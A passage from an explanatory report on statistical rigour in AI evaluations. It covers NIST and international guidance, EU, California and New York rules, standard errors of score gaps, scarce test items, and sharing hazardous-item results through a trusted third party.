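The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several documents on evaluations in 2026, all of them voluntary. The most relevant to the signal-to-noise ratio is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact items in the test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include item-sampling noise. NIST wants evaluators to specify which one they are reporting. In the sample entry, the ratio is 8.0 for benchmark accuracy and 3.6 for generalized accuracy.

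NIST also tried a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses both to predict the results. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though it needs more assumptions. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The models averaged about 83 percent on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, which used small tables of data, they usually gave consistent answers to the same question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, about logical fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more, so more runs would make more difference there.

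A broader NIST draft, opened for comment in January, covers automated tests from planning to reporting, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to account for both kinds of noise and to consider publishing results for each item, but objects that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models, because two agents with the same score can fail differently. A developer can fix or block the tasks that an agent always fails, but nobody knows when to step in if an agent fails at random.

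Guidance on trials with people is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated November 24, announced a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Comments are open until February 22.

Ten governments and government bodies, including the UK, the US and the European Union, have also agreed on guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running several trials per item, calculating in advance how many items the test needs, and publishing a standard error or an interval with every result. It also recommends recording the model version, the company that ran the model, the exact version of the test code, the reasoning effort and any safeguards. These recommendations cover most of the sample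 entry, but not the standard error of a gap or the number of comparisons. The guidance also leaves out propensity evaluations and trials with people, and only partly covers agents.

### What the law requires

The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the method is sound), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the evaluation). A developer would struggle to show that a score without a standard error meets these requirements, but the code doesn't set a number of runs or a minimum signal-to-noise ratio.

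California's SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't require repeated runs, measures of uncertainty, or enough detail for someone else to replicate a test. But developers must describe how they take national and international standards into account, which could give NIST's voluntary guidance some influence.

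The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, which has no such requirement.

### Cost and scarce items

Developers often publish system cards under time pressure, and every extra requirement adds work. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit that work by asking only for facts that a careful evaluator would already have. They wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many of the criteria could be met in a few sentences.

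Evaluators can calculate the standard error of the gap between two models' scores without extra testing. If each model attempts each item once, the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on every item, takes the standard deviation of those differences and divides it by the square root of the number of items. This standard error includes both run-to-run and item-sampling noise.

Evaluators need extra runs only to separate the two kinds of noise, and they can repeat just some of the items. With 400 items, an evaluator could pick 80 at random and run them a second time, which adds 20 percent more runs. If the two runs disagree on 16 of the 80, the run variance is about 0.10, accurate to within roughly a fifth. Five runs of every item would be better, but for agent tasks that take hours, a partial repeat is much better than a single run with no estimate of run variance.

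The shortage of items is harder to solve. Experts have to write them, and good testing practice leaves only some of them for the final score. The International Network recommends tuning prompts and settings on one part of a test and measuring the final score on another, because tuning and scoring on the same items would make the model look better than it is. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning. A test with 500 items would then have 100 to 150 left for the final score. For two models that each pass about half the items in one run, the smallest gap with a signal-to-noise ratio of five would rise from 11 percentage points to between 20 and 25.

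The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large test doesn't need to give up so many items. An evaluator with a small test could tune on public items about the same skill and save the expert-written ones for the final score. If the test is still too small, the report should state the smallest gap the test could have detected. For example, a developer who can't write another 1,000 virology questions can still tell readers that a 15-point rise might have gone unnoticed.

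### Hazardous items and a trusted third party

Publishing dangerous test questions could help attackers and would let future models learn the answers, but the calculations don't require the questions. A file with a code number for each item, a code number for its group, and a pass or fail for each trial would be enough. For the sample entry, the file would contain 4,000 pass-or-fail results. Anyone could use it to calculate the paired gap, correct for groups, estimate both kinds of noise and run an exact test.

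Even such a file might reveal how much help the model could give with a particular pathogen, if all the items in a group were about that pathogen and a reader worked out which one it was. A developer worried about this could send the file to a trusted third party, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which would publish only the gap and its standard error. McCaslin and colleagues already recommend a version of this for other sensitive details. The developer leaves them out of the public report, shows them to an independent body, and includes a statement from that body.

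A third party could also do things that a single developer can't. If several companies ran the same items and sent in their results, it could compare their models item by item and measure the gaps between them much more precisely than readers can from separate system cards. It could keep the thresholds that developers registered in advance. If developers had to send in the results of every test they ran, it could also count the comparisons, including those left out of the system cards.

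The third party couldn't detect systematic errors from the marks alone, though, because a broken item looks the same in the file as a hard one. It would also need some of the items and the records of what the models did. For example, in a customer service test, the Princeton researchers had a language model check full records of agents' work against a list of rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't show. Reading such records takes far longer than checking a file of marks, so a third party would probably have to work from a sample.

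### The ratio or the interval

If regulators or customers adopted a ratio of five as a pass mark, developers would have a reason to aim for it. A company that wanted to advertise an improvement could count only run-to-run noise, which raises the ratio from 3.6 to 8.0 in the sample entry. A company that preferred not to find a rise in a dangerous skill could use fewer items. Neither company would have to falsify anything. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by asking concrete questions, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. Reuel and colleagues avoid pass marks and grades, and only show readers what a report leaves out.

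A threshold registered in advance for each test stops a developer from explaining away a result after seeing it, just as a pass mark does. The developer can also base that threshold on the number of comparisons and the harm a miss would do.

Reports should give the gap, its standard error and a labelled 95 percent interval, and let readers calculate the ratio. The ratio alone doesn't show the size of the effect, because a trivial rise can reach a ratio of five on a very large test. Readers can also use the interval to check whether the largest plausible rise is within an acceptable margin, as in a non-inferiority test.

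Arawjo cites experiments in which people treated error bars as all-or-nothing boundaries, and suggests bars that fade gradually from the 95 percent interval to the 99 and 99.9 percent intervals. Such bars would suit safety results, where one reader may want to act at two standard errors and another at five.
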